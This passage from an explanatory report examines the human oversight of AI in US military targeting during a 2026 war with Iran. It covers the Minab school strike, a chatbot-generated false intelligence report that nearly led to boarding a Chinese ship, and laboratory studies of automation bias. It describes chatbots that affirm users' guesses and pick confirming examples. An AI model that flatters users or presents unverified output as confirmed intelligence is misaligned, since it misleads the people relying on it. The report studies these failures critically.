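A later reviewer could still have caught the mistake. The Washington Post found from satellite images that the school had its own entrances by early 2016, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from 2017. A list of Iranian businesses also included the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers would normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for closer analysis by computer vision. But a reviewer who has only the current image and the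 label "military" sees buildings inside a military area. To recognize that the new walls matter, the reviewer would have to compare the image with an older one or ask when somebody last confirmed the label.

Vetting would have tested the intelligence again, but The Decoder describes it as optional and says nobody outside knows whether Central Command did it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

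Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to this account, senior commanders bypassed those warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the reason was "expediency". If they are right, this was a worse failure than not noticing that the data was old, because the commanders saw the warnings and chose not to act on them, so a course that taught them to ask about the data's age would have told them something they already knew. The claim is serious, and it rests on unnamed sources who spoke to one outlet. It would be easy to confirm or refute from the database's own records.

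Staff cuts may have removed another safeguard. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped the centre's work on updating them. Bryant spoke on the record, which makes his account more credible, but he is defending an office he used to work for. He also said that people in the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date while he was there. Even without the cuts, the centre might therefore not have updated the list for this school in time.

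### Whether AI was to blame

Albergotti's report appeared on Semafor, a news site, on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike. Former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him the fault lay with the people who collect intelligence and compile target lists years ahead. The naval compound was a fixed site that had probably been on such a list for a long time, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. His sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

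By November, O'Connor could point to several press reports in which the causes included ignored warnings, outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI. Most of this is compatible with Semafor's story, because Semafor's sources were explaining where the false belief came from, while the charge of over-reliance is about why nobody corrected it. People can write a bad entry by hand in 2013, and software can then put it on a prioritised list in 2026, where it looks as current as the other entries.

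Maven helped plan the campaign. According to the Washington Post's sources, it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them, but none of the sources could say that it had suggested the school. One former senior official told the paper that he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list, and warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved.

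To show automation bias at Minab, an investigator would need to know what the reviewers saw on their screens, whether they skipped checks they would have made on a list compiled by hand, and how accurate Maven's other suggestions were. None of that is public. The claim that the information was outdated is well supported, because leaks to several outlets fit the satellite images. Over-reliance on AI is a plausible contributing cause, but the only public evidence for it is the conclusion of unnamed officials. Semafor's stronger claim, that AI was not to blame, is no better supported, and its sources made it when the formal investigation had barely begun.

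Albergotti makes a fair point that software could have prevented the strike. A program that compares old and new images would probably have detected the walls, but somebody would have had to run it on this site and read the result. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up the same error.

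### The unpublished inquiries

After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three phases. The first two establish whether the weapon hit its target and what it did. In the third, analysts review all the relevant images and other intelligence for a fuller account of what happened. Cohen reports that the military had finished the first two phases for Minab within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third. His sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation, led from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third phase, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at once.

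The investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April. *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon still hadn't released them in late November, when O'Connor wrote. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

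The delay affects military learning as well as public accountability. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although it could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. Analysts in other cells can't learn to look for a kind of mistake if nobody will describe it to them. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

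### How much time 1,000 targets leave for each

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The military hasn't published how many people reviewed them, so the staffing in this table is hypothetical. The table also assumes that the people on duty do nothing else and take no breaks.

| Task | People on duty at any moment | Period | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
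| Approving each strike | 1 commander or delegate | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Giving legal advice | 3 lawyers | 24 hours | 4 minutes |
| Reviewing the intelligence | 20 analysts | 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| Reviewing the intelligence, starting earlier | 20 analysts | 48 hours | 58 minutes |

Keeping 20 analysts on duty around the clock takes 60 people in eight-hour shifts. If two analysts have to check each target separately, each has half as much time to spend on it.

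The first day need not have been as hurried as the table suggests, because staff had prepared many of the targets long before. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent thousands of hours identifying sites. The United States had been drawing up plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades, though planners also added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks. But old target information is useful only if somebody updates it. Even ten hours of careful work on the Minab compound in 2012 would have left planners with an outdated description, because the site had since changed.

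Rechecking an existing target takes much less time than developing a new one. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target with a recent image and a public map. Twenty analysts could then check a thousand targets in a little over eight hours. If each comparison took an hour, they would need 50 hours. The United States and Israel chose the date of the attack, so on these assumptions a lack of time is a poor excuse for not checking the first day's fixed targets. Three people familiar with vetting told the Washington Post that, given the speed and scale of the operation, older targets may not have been rechecked.

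Nobody can review targets that turn up during the fighting the week before. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

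Even with training, the person who approves strikes can't examine the evidence for a target in 86 seconds, but they can check whether somebody else has. Software could help by sorting the 1,000 targets by the date on which a person last confirmed what each one was. If the commander approved the recently confirmed targets in batches and spent the day on the 50 with the oldest dates, each of those would get nearly half an hour. This works only if the dates are accurate, so an entry that someone reopened and saved last month without looking at a new image shouldn't count as confirmed last month.

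### Central Command's changes

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Central Command has also added more publicly available information and tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise strikes.

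These changes are well suited to the error described in the leaked account. A comparison with public sources might have turned up the play area or the business listing. But Maven can't correct the authoritative databases, and until a person does, the same wrong entry can reach anyone who uses the database without going through Maven. The 2019 note had the same weakness, because it was correct but in a different system.

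Nobody has published how accurate the new flags are, but even fairly accurate software will raise mostly false alarms if few targets have become civilian buildings. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets have, and the software flags nine of them along with 10% of the other 990. Only 9 of the 108 flags, or one in 12, are right. At half an hour per flag, checking them all takes 54 hours, or less than three hours each for 20 analysts. That is little work for removing nine civilian buildings from a strike list. But a reviewer who finds that 11 out of 12 flags are false alarms may start to dismiss them without looking. The software also misses one civilian building, and a reviewer who has come to depend on the flags will probably leave it on the list.

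If CNN's sources are right about the ignored warnings, adding more warnings won't be enough. A flag would need to delay the strike until a named person had reviewed newer evidence and recorded what it was. Commanders could still override the delay in an emergency, but an investigator would know who had done it and why. Public accounts of the changes don't mention such a rule.

### The Chinese ship

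At Minab, the reports describe an old database entry and leave AI's role uncertain. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes another case from the same war in which an AI error was central. In the spring, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship.

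Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Officials found the mistake when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. By then aircraft were in the air and, according to two of CNN's four unnamed sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board. One source called the report "entirely false" and thought it had "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command didn't immediately respond to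 a request for comment, so there is no official account to compare with the leak.

The analyst's first task was to compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts. How much to doubt the answer depended on the base rate. Suppose one cargo in 10,000 contains nuclear components, and the chatbot identifies 90% of those but also wrongly reports such components in 1% of other cargoes. A positive answer multiplies the odds by 90, but the probability is still less than 1%. If earlier intelligence had already raised the probability for this ship to one in 100, the same answer would raise it to about 48%. That would justify checking the documents urgently, but would hardly justify an armed boarding of a Chinese ship.

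Using AI to draft the report did a different kind of harm. Readers can recognize a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but once this one was in the standard format, they apparently took it for conventional intelligence, in which they would expect an analyst to have weighed the sources. One sentence could have prevented this: "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest and intercepts, and nobody has confirmed it." Without such a sentence, the report would have fallen short of the American analytic standards whether or not the cargo was real.

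Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. Keating treats the ship incident as close to a textbook case of automation bias. It was certainly nearly a commission error, but whether the analyst relied on the chatbot more than its accuracy warranted depends on how well it had done on similar questions and what the analyst checked. Keating notes that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot.

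A check of the original intelligence stopped the boarding. Officials could make this check because the intelligence still existed and they had access to it, and they didn't need to know how language models work. They made it only after the aircraft had taken off, and the public doesn't know what prompted them. According to Schuler, the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so another command might not have looked. One success also doesn't show how often such checks work, because a false report that nobody traced back to its sources would still pass for a true one. The Senate committee's draft bill would require the Pentagon to collect reports of near misses like this one, which until now have reached the public only through leaks.

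## Laboratory experiments on reliance on automated advice

Unlike accident inquiries and leaks, experiments can show how often people accept bad advice, because the experimenters decide when the advice is wrong. They give people a task with a known answer, such as classifying an image, and supply advice that is sometimes wrong. Then they compare the results with how well people do without advice.

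The comparison matters because people also make mistakes on their own. Suppose 40% of analysts mistake a grain trailer for a launcher after a detector has labelled it one. The label did little harm if 35% would have made that mistake without it, but it caused most of the errors if only 5% would have.

Experimenters also choose whether to tell participants the correct answers. In many studies, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, people see the aid's judgement, decide whether to accept it and are then told the answer, so they gradually learn how good the aid is. Other experimenters never reveal the answers, which is closer to a targeting officer's position.

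### Missed events and false instructions

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that they tested 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, the students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in a red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

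Each student faced 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a false instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Neither group received an announcement of these events, so the difference came from having an aid that usually announced events. Besides these omission errors, students with the aid made commission errors, obeying an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%) although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

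These students underrated the aid, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. But the joystick needed constant attention, and waiting for an announcement was easier than watching the gauges. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experimental studies, describes a similar mismatch among radiologists, who rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI but relied on it anyway. Asking operators whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to predict how they will use it.

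The aid still improved the students' overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89. An armed force that looked only at this average would adopt the aid, and might be right to. But it would also be accepting a new kind of error, and how serious those errors were would depend on what the unannounced events were.

In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, having a second student watch the same instruments made no detectable difference to either kind of error. The second student also had to solve arithmetic problems, much as a second approver in a targeting cell has other duties.

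Omission errors may be harder to prevent than false alarms, because a false alarm at least shows the reader where to look. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which people had more trouble noticing a target that an AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Radiologists interpret images for a living, so they resemble intelligence analysts more than students do. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that appeared to be from an AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

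| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong, though even the most experienced group then got more than half of the mammograms wrong. When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference, so a hospital or an army that judged its staff by results on ordinary cases could conclude that novices with AI were as good as experts.

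The study compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions but included no unaided readings. Part of each drop may therefore reflect help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. The researchers also chose the error rate, 12 in 40, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how often a working product misleads them.

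Experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. This may be because these AI errors were false alarms, which an expert can reject by looking at the marked spot and recognising a normal variation. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so experts may be more susceptible to such errors than these results suggest.

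People can read an image correctly and still follow wrong automated advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw risk estimates that contradicted the images. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. The military equivalent would be an analyst who can see that an object is probably a trailer but recommends a strike because the system rates it a high-priority target. Testing analysts only on recognising objects would miss this error.

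### Random advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to targeting. Participants saw eight aerial-style images one after another, for 0.65 seconds each, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times. The robot described itself as fallible, but participants didn't know that its advice was random.

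| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants had some reason to change their answers. If there are two possible answers and the errors are independent, someone who is right 72% of the time should defer only to an adviser who is right more often. The robot was right half the time, but participants never found out which answers were correct, and those online rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

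Most participants acted as if the robot was good, although they had no evidence that it was. They could in principle have noticed that it disagreed with them on half of the trials. But a robot that was right 90% of the time would also have disagreed with someone who was right 72% of the time on about 32% of trials. Over 12 trials, that is about four disagreements instead of six, a difference too small to reveal that the advice was random.

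Online participants reversed 68% of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed aloud, and nearly as many (65%) when a machine showed its classification in a text box. Military software usually presents advice in the second way, as plain text on a screen.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures. It tested memory for a symbol that had vanished, so participants couldn't check anything, whereas an analyst with access to older images can. The result applies best to an operator who has only a first impression and the system's advice to choose between.

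### Why a more accurate system can leave its errors uncaught

Suppose an operator and a system each assign one of two labels to an object. The operator is correct 80% of the time, the system is correct 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the system is right and the operator wrong 196 times, while the operator is right and the system wrong 16 times. The system is therefore right in 92% of the cases where they disagree.

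Deferring to the system is sensible for this operator because it produces 20 errors instead of 200, but it also means the operator catches none of the system's errors. To pick out the 16 system errors among the 212 disagreements, the operator would need more than general scepticism. They would need further information about the case, such as an older image or data from a second sensor.

Checking also becomes less rewarding as a system improves. A careful reviewer finds about one error in every ten checks if 10% of the outputs are wrong, but if only 0.1% are wrong, the reviewer may do hundreds of checks without finding any and will probably begin to hurry. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review which found that higher accuracy can strengthen users' trust and so make automation bias more likely. They also describe an experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses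 relied on it more and made more errors.

A more accurate detector may still be the safer choice even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an old detector makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 70, leaving 30. A new one makes 20 errors and reviewers catch two, leaving 18. But if snow raises the new detector's errors to 200 and reviewers still catch only one in ten, 180 get through. The reviewers formed their checking habits during the months when the detector worked well, so their checks fail when the unit most needs them.

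These figures are invented. The student, mammogram and robot experiments show that people miss an aid's errors, but because they didn't vary the aid's accuracy, they don't show how quickly the problem grows as errors become rarer.

### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

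On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The outcome depended heavily on which partner was stronger. If people were better alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). If the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers, whose work Vaccaro and colleagues cite, found both patterns with the same interface and equally accurate AI:

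| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can see when the AI has mislabelled one, but someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has no basis for deciding when to disagree with it.

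This complicates the idea of human approval as a safeguard. As detectors improve, more military tasks will resemble the hotel review task, and a person who overrules the software will usually make the result less accurate. But accuracy on the AI's task is a narrow measure. An operator who is worse than the software at spotting vehicles may know that a convoy has permission to use the road. The law also still requires somebody to verify the target. Operators add more by supplying what the software lacks than by second-guessing its classifications.

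Only three of the 106 experiments tested such a division of work, with separate parts of the task assigned to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave advice on the whole task and a person made the final decision.

Human-AI combinations also lost accuracy on decisions with a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but did better at creating content such as text or images (*g* = 0.19, though this gain could be due to chance). Drafting therefore looks like a more promising use than target classification. But a pleasing draft can still contain a false sentence. The studies also end in mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about today's language models.

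### When explanations help

Designers often add explanations in the hope that users will notice when the advice is wrong. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, neither explanations nor displayed confidence scores made a significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same research, found that when AI advice came with explanations and participants learned afterwards whether each answer had been right, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, whereas explanations without that feedback were associated with worse results.

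Feedback lets people discover how good explanations differ from bad ones. A soldier who sees 50 heat maps and learns which labels were wrong may notice that the errors come with maps that highlight shadows. The maps alone would not reveal this. The evidence on feedback comes from comparing different studies, however, and those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

Many of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review found that explanations raised acceptance without improving judgement. Heat maps on mammograms helped radiologists when the AI was right but encouraged them to overdiagnose when it was wrong, probably because they focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In another experiment, explanations made users more confident without correcting the bias from their first impressions of the system. Complicated explanations added to users' mental workload, and very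 simple ones left people especially vulnerable to wrong advice.

Explanations are probably helpful, rather than merely persuasive, when they make the answer easier to check. If software draws a route through a maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. If the explanation is only that the route has "favourable path characteristics", the user has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust.

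The heat map of the supposed launcher fails this test because a grain trailer could produce the same one. A picture of the same spot in harvest season, with the object attached to a tractor, could settle the question in seconds. For a generated summary, a link to the exact sentence in the original report makes checking easier. A paragraph on why the model rated the report credible gives the analyst one more thing to check.

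The evidence for this account is indirect. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that found people were more likely to overtrust a system when its output was harder to verify. They also describe a personnel-selection experiment in which people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions, and a condensed display of the data led participants to check less. In another study, giving non-experts relevant knowledge of the subject made them rely less on wrong predictions. Each result fits the idea that people catch errors when they can look for them without too much effort, but none of these experiments isolated the effort of checking from everything else that an explanation changes.

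### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

Chatbots combine advice and explanation in the same fluent text. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested people's reliance on a chatbot using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a radio and its battery cost £110 together, and the radio costs £100 more than the battery. Many people answer that the battery costs £10, but it costs £5.

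In the first of three experiments, 121 people attempted seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale for each. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

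Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 80% of the time. The 80% figure overstates the harm, because people working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many participants would have reached the same wrong answer without help. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure, but it includes people who did not open the chatbot. If those people did as well as the group without a chatbot, accuracy among those who opened it fell by about 27 percentage points.

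The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. They consider it broader than automation bias. The experiments found a high rate of commission errors, but they recorded participants' answers and not their reasoning, so someone who read the rationale carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered. Wharton Executive Education (2026) goes further in its summary for managers, presenting AI as a third mode of thought that influences today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation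 do, but results from seven puzzles can't establish that.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Unaided accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. Among people under time pressure who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71% when it was right, which is higher than unaided accuracy without time pressure, and 12% when it was wrong. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so these results may partly reflect differences between frequent users and other participants. In the third experiment, small payments and immediate feedback roughly doubled how often people rejected wrong answers, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

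### True examples that mislead

A chatbot can mislead without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 online participants try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was simply that all three numbers had to be even. Participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another example from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. They made three guesses in all. Different groups had chatbots with different instructions:

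| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot behaved much like the version instructed to confirm the guess. Someone who guessed "even numbers that go up by two" might then see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. Suppose only 1 in 50 random sets of even numbers goes up by two. A participant who thinks the chatbot picks its examples at random will take 8-10-12 to multiply the odds of the guess by 50. But the chatbot would have offered such an example whichever rule was true, so the real likelihood ratio is 1.

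Batista and Griffiths prove that this is a general problem, even for people who reason perfectly from what they think they are seeing. Let p(h) be the probability that a user gives to rule h, and therefore also how often such users state it as their guess. After seeing an example d, the user applies Bayes' rule:

p(h given d) = p(d given h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)

Here p(d) is the sum of p(d given h) × p(h) over all the rules. Because the chatbot picks examples to fit whatever rule the user states, p(d) is also how often example d appears. To average the new belief over all examples, we multiply by p(d) and add up, which cancels the division by p(d) and leaves p(h). A large group of users is therefore no closer to the truth than before, though each user tends to grow surer of the rule he or she happened to state.

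Every example in the experiment obeyed the true rule, so checking them one at a time would have revealed no errors. Likewise, an analyst who tells a chatbot that a building is probably a command post could get ten accurate citations but none of the forty reports that mention patients.

Half of the participants finished the experiment within 5.4 minutes, and they had little at stake, since each earned $1.10. More people dropped out of the group with random examples than out of the other groups, which may have affected its figures. But the gap between 29.5% and 5.9% is large, and related research is consistent with it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots giving advice were 49% more likely than people to affirm the user's existing view, and users became more convinced that they were right.

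People can also follow a system selectively, when its advice fits what they already believe. Romeo and Conti cite three studies that found no general automation bias. In one, participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more likely to act on low scores from an algorithm when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Analysts reviewing a list of suspected militants could be selective in the same way, and a low overall rate of agreement with the software wouldn't reveal it.

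### Students, online volunteers and trained soldiers

Most of these participants had no training in the task and nothing at stake. Professional knowledge should help, since someone who knows what a launcher looks like can recognise more of a detector's errors. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. The mammogram results show that experience can still be far from enough. Vaccaro and colleagues found that how well people and AI worked together did not differ significantly between types of participant.

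Real stakes could make operators rely on automated advice more or less than laboratory participants do. An operator who might kill civilians has a strong reason to check again, but may also be tired, responsible for several screens and under orders to work quickly. Romeo and Conti describe a simulated task in which participants in the high-risk condition trusted an imperfect warning system more, particularly under a heavy workload. Simulated risk is a weak substitute for real risk, so this result is only a reason not to assume that danger makes people sceptical.

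The experiments also use error rates chosen for the experimenter's convenience. About half of the advice was wrong in the robot and puzzle studies, and 30% was wrong in the main part of the mammogram study. Soldiers who used such a system every day and learned the outcomes would soon discover how bad it was. With a system that erred once in 500 outputs, they might go for weeks without seeing a mistake. An hour-long experiment cannot reproduce either situation, so a finding that "people follow wrong advice 80% of the time" is not a forecast for a targeting cell.

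Laboratory experiments also lack the rank and routine of military work. Students who overrule a robot don't have to explain their decision to a senior officer, and volunteers solving puzzles haven't spent months watching colleagues approve every item on a list. Soldiers have also learned procedures for identifying targets, which might make them more careful or might only make them faster. Researchers have begun to run such experiments with cadets and officers, which addresses the lack of training, but the participants still face no real danger.

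## Experiments and surveys with cadets and officers

The main experiment on soldiers' reliance on AI advice was based on a study of civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simple military task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. A journal published the study in 2024, and the researchers later repeated it with cadets.

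### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants used a guide to identifying features to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In eight rounds out of nine, on average, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that its testing and training were still under way. The advice was right only about half the time under either description.

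Horowitz and Kahn compared how often people changed their answers with how much they already knew about AI. They scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, familiarity with the subject and experience using or programming computers. In their statistical model, people who scored 0 changed their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. In their view, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot judge it better.

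But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. An adviser who is right half the time will contradict about half of anyone's answers, so people who changed 25% of their answers sided with the adviser in roughly half of the disagreements, and some of those changes corrected errors. The curve shows who relied on the AI more, but not who relied on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence on over-reliance from people who did badly during practice. Among those with little AI background, about 50% of the changes the researchers examined turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the rest turned a right answer into a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% were improvements.

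It is also unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little". In the simple averages, people changed their answers most often at a score of around 0.2, which was typical of the sample. The model's published coefficients put the peak at about 0.42, higher than at least three-quarters of participants scored. The coefficients give 16% only for a perfect score, which nobody achieved. At 0.9, near the highest score in the sample, they give about 19%, close to the 20% for people with no background. The quiz was also hard, and only 25 people answered both of its questions correctly. The study therefore provides little evidence about experts.

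For armed forces, the most useful part of the finding is that people with a little knowledge of AI follow it more often than people with none. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them accept more AI recommendations, whether or not those are correct. A quiz on how neural networks work would not reveal this. Instructors would have to give the soldiers some wrong recommendations after the course and count how many they accepted.

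Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers in more than 25% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every practice round right. The skilled group responded more to how the AI was described, changing about 20% of their answers when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. The unskilled group changed their answers about equally often under both descriptions.

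### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz, with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, ran the same experiment on future Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

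The study counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft's wings and tail to check the advice against the guide.

| | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Didn't change their answer to follow right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
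| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets made commission errors less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues also count the fourth row of the table as algorithm aversion, and on that measure they found no significant difference between the groups.

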